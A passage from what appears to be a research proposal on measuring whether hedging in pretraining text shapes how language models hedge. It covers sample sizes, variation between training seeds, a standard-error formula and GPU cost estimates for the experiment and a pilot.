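Detecting a smaller effect takes many more answers, about 6,950 per model for a fall from 12% to 10.5%. Testing whether post-training removes an effect is also harder, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own error. If post-training removed the whole 3-point fall, detecting that would take roughly 3,270 answers from each of four models. Answers are easy to generate, so none of these sample sizes is a serious obstacle.

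### How many training runs

If a study trains only one model on each kind of text, collecting more answers from the two models can establish that they hedge at different rates, but not that the text caused the difference. Each training run starts from random parameters and processes the text in a random order, so even two models trained on identical text will differ.

Some results vary much more between runs than others. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), researchers trained three-billion-parameter models with and without a first stage of training on artificial sequences, using three random seeds. The extra stage improved average benchmark scores by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which used smaller models,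 some runs of the same set-up gained from the extra stage and others lost. Hedging is a habit of language, so it may be as unstable as the grammar scores.

The benchmark scores also varied a little. Without the extra stage, the three seeds averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, a spread more than half the size of the 0.9-point gain in the BeyondWeb experiment.

*PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 training runs, ten at each of five model sizes, and reassuringly found that most were highly consistent, with a few outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that models trained with different seeds converge more reliably on common words and function words than on rarer ones. "May" and "might" could therefore vary less between runs than "undoubtedly". But small models diverged early in training and never fully reconverged,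 which is a disadvantage for a study that uses them to save money.

Post-training also adds variation. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models with five random seeds and found that accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points on one language test (a variance of 18.2) but only about 0.3 points on another (a variance of 0.07). Researchers should therefore repeat both pretraining and post-training.

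If each text trains $k$ models and each model gives $n$ answers, the standard error of the difference between two texts is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{kn}\right)},$$

where $p$ is the typical hedging rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that rate between training runs. More answers shrink only the second term. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1.5 percentage points. With one model per text, the standard error stays above 2.1 points however many questions the researchers ask, so a 3-point difference would be unconvincing. With five models per text and 1,630 answers from each, it falls to about 1.1 points.

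The value of 1.5 is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured how much hedging varies between training runs. An easy way to start would be to measure it in the OLMo models, since Li and colleagues trained two at each share of 4chan text. One pair gives only a rough estimate of the variation, but combining all six pairs would give a better one. The four models in the experiment with posts from X are less useful because they differ in size and developer as well as in random seed, and Xing and colleagues calculated effect sizes from the variation between them.

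### What it would cost

Wettig and colleagues needed 183 hours on an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens. The OLMo runs took a similar time, up to 192 hours each. Training five models on each of six texts (four rewritten and two unaltered) would take 30 runs, or about 5,500 hours. Renting the chip at $3 an hour would cost roughly $16,500.

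If the experimental text made up 10% of the total, each version would need about 2.9 billion tokens. There is enough forum text for that, even if matching the texts eliminates most of it. Rewriting the text would add to the cost, but a small model may be good enough. In BeyondWeb, training on web pages rewritten by a three-billion-parameter model gave nearly the same average accuracy as training on pages rewritten by an eight-billion-parameter one (48.8% against 49.2%). That work didn't require precise control over hedges, so a small model would first have to pass the checks for distorted certainty.

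Human ratings could be expensive. Cima and colleagues aimed for about 2,500 participants per experiment to detect small differences. Post-training and the erosion test should cost much less than pretraining because they use far less text.

A pilot would cost even less. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 models of 50 million parameters in about 360 hours, so 100 such models would take about 70 hours, or $210 at the same price. These models are too small to answer many questions correctly, but researchers could have them continue forum threads and articles, then count the hedges in the output. That would test whether base models copy the hedging in their training text and show how much hedging varies from run to run.
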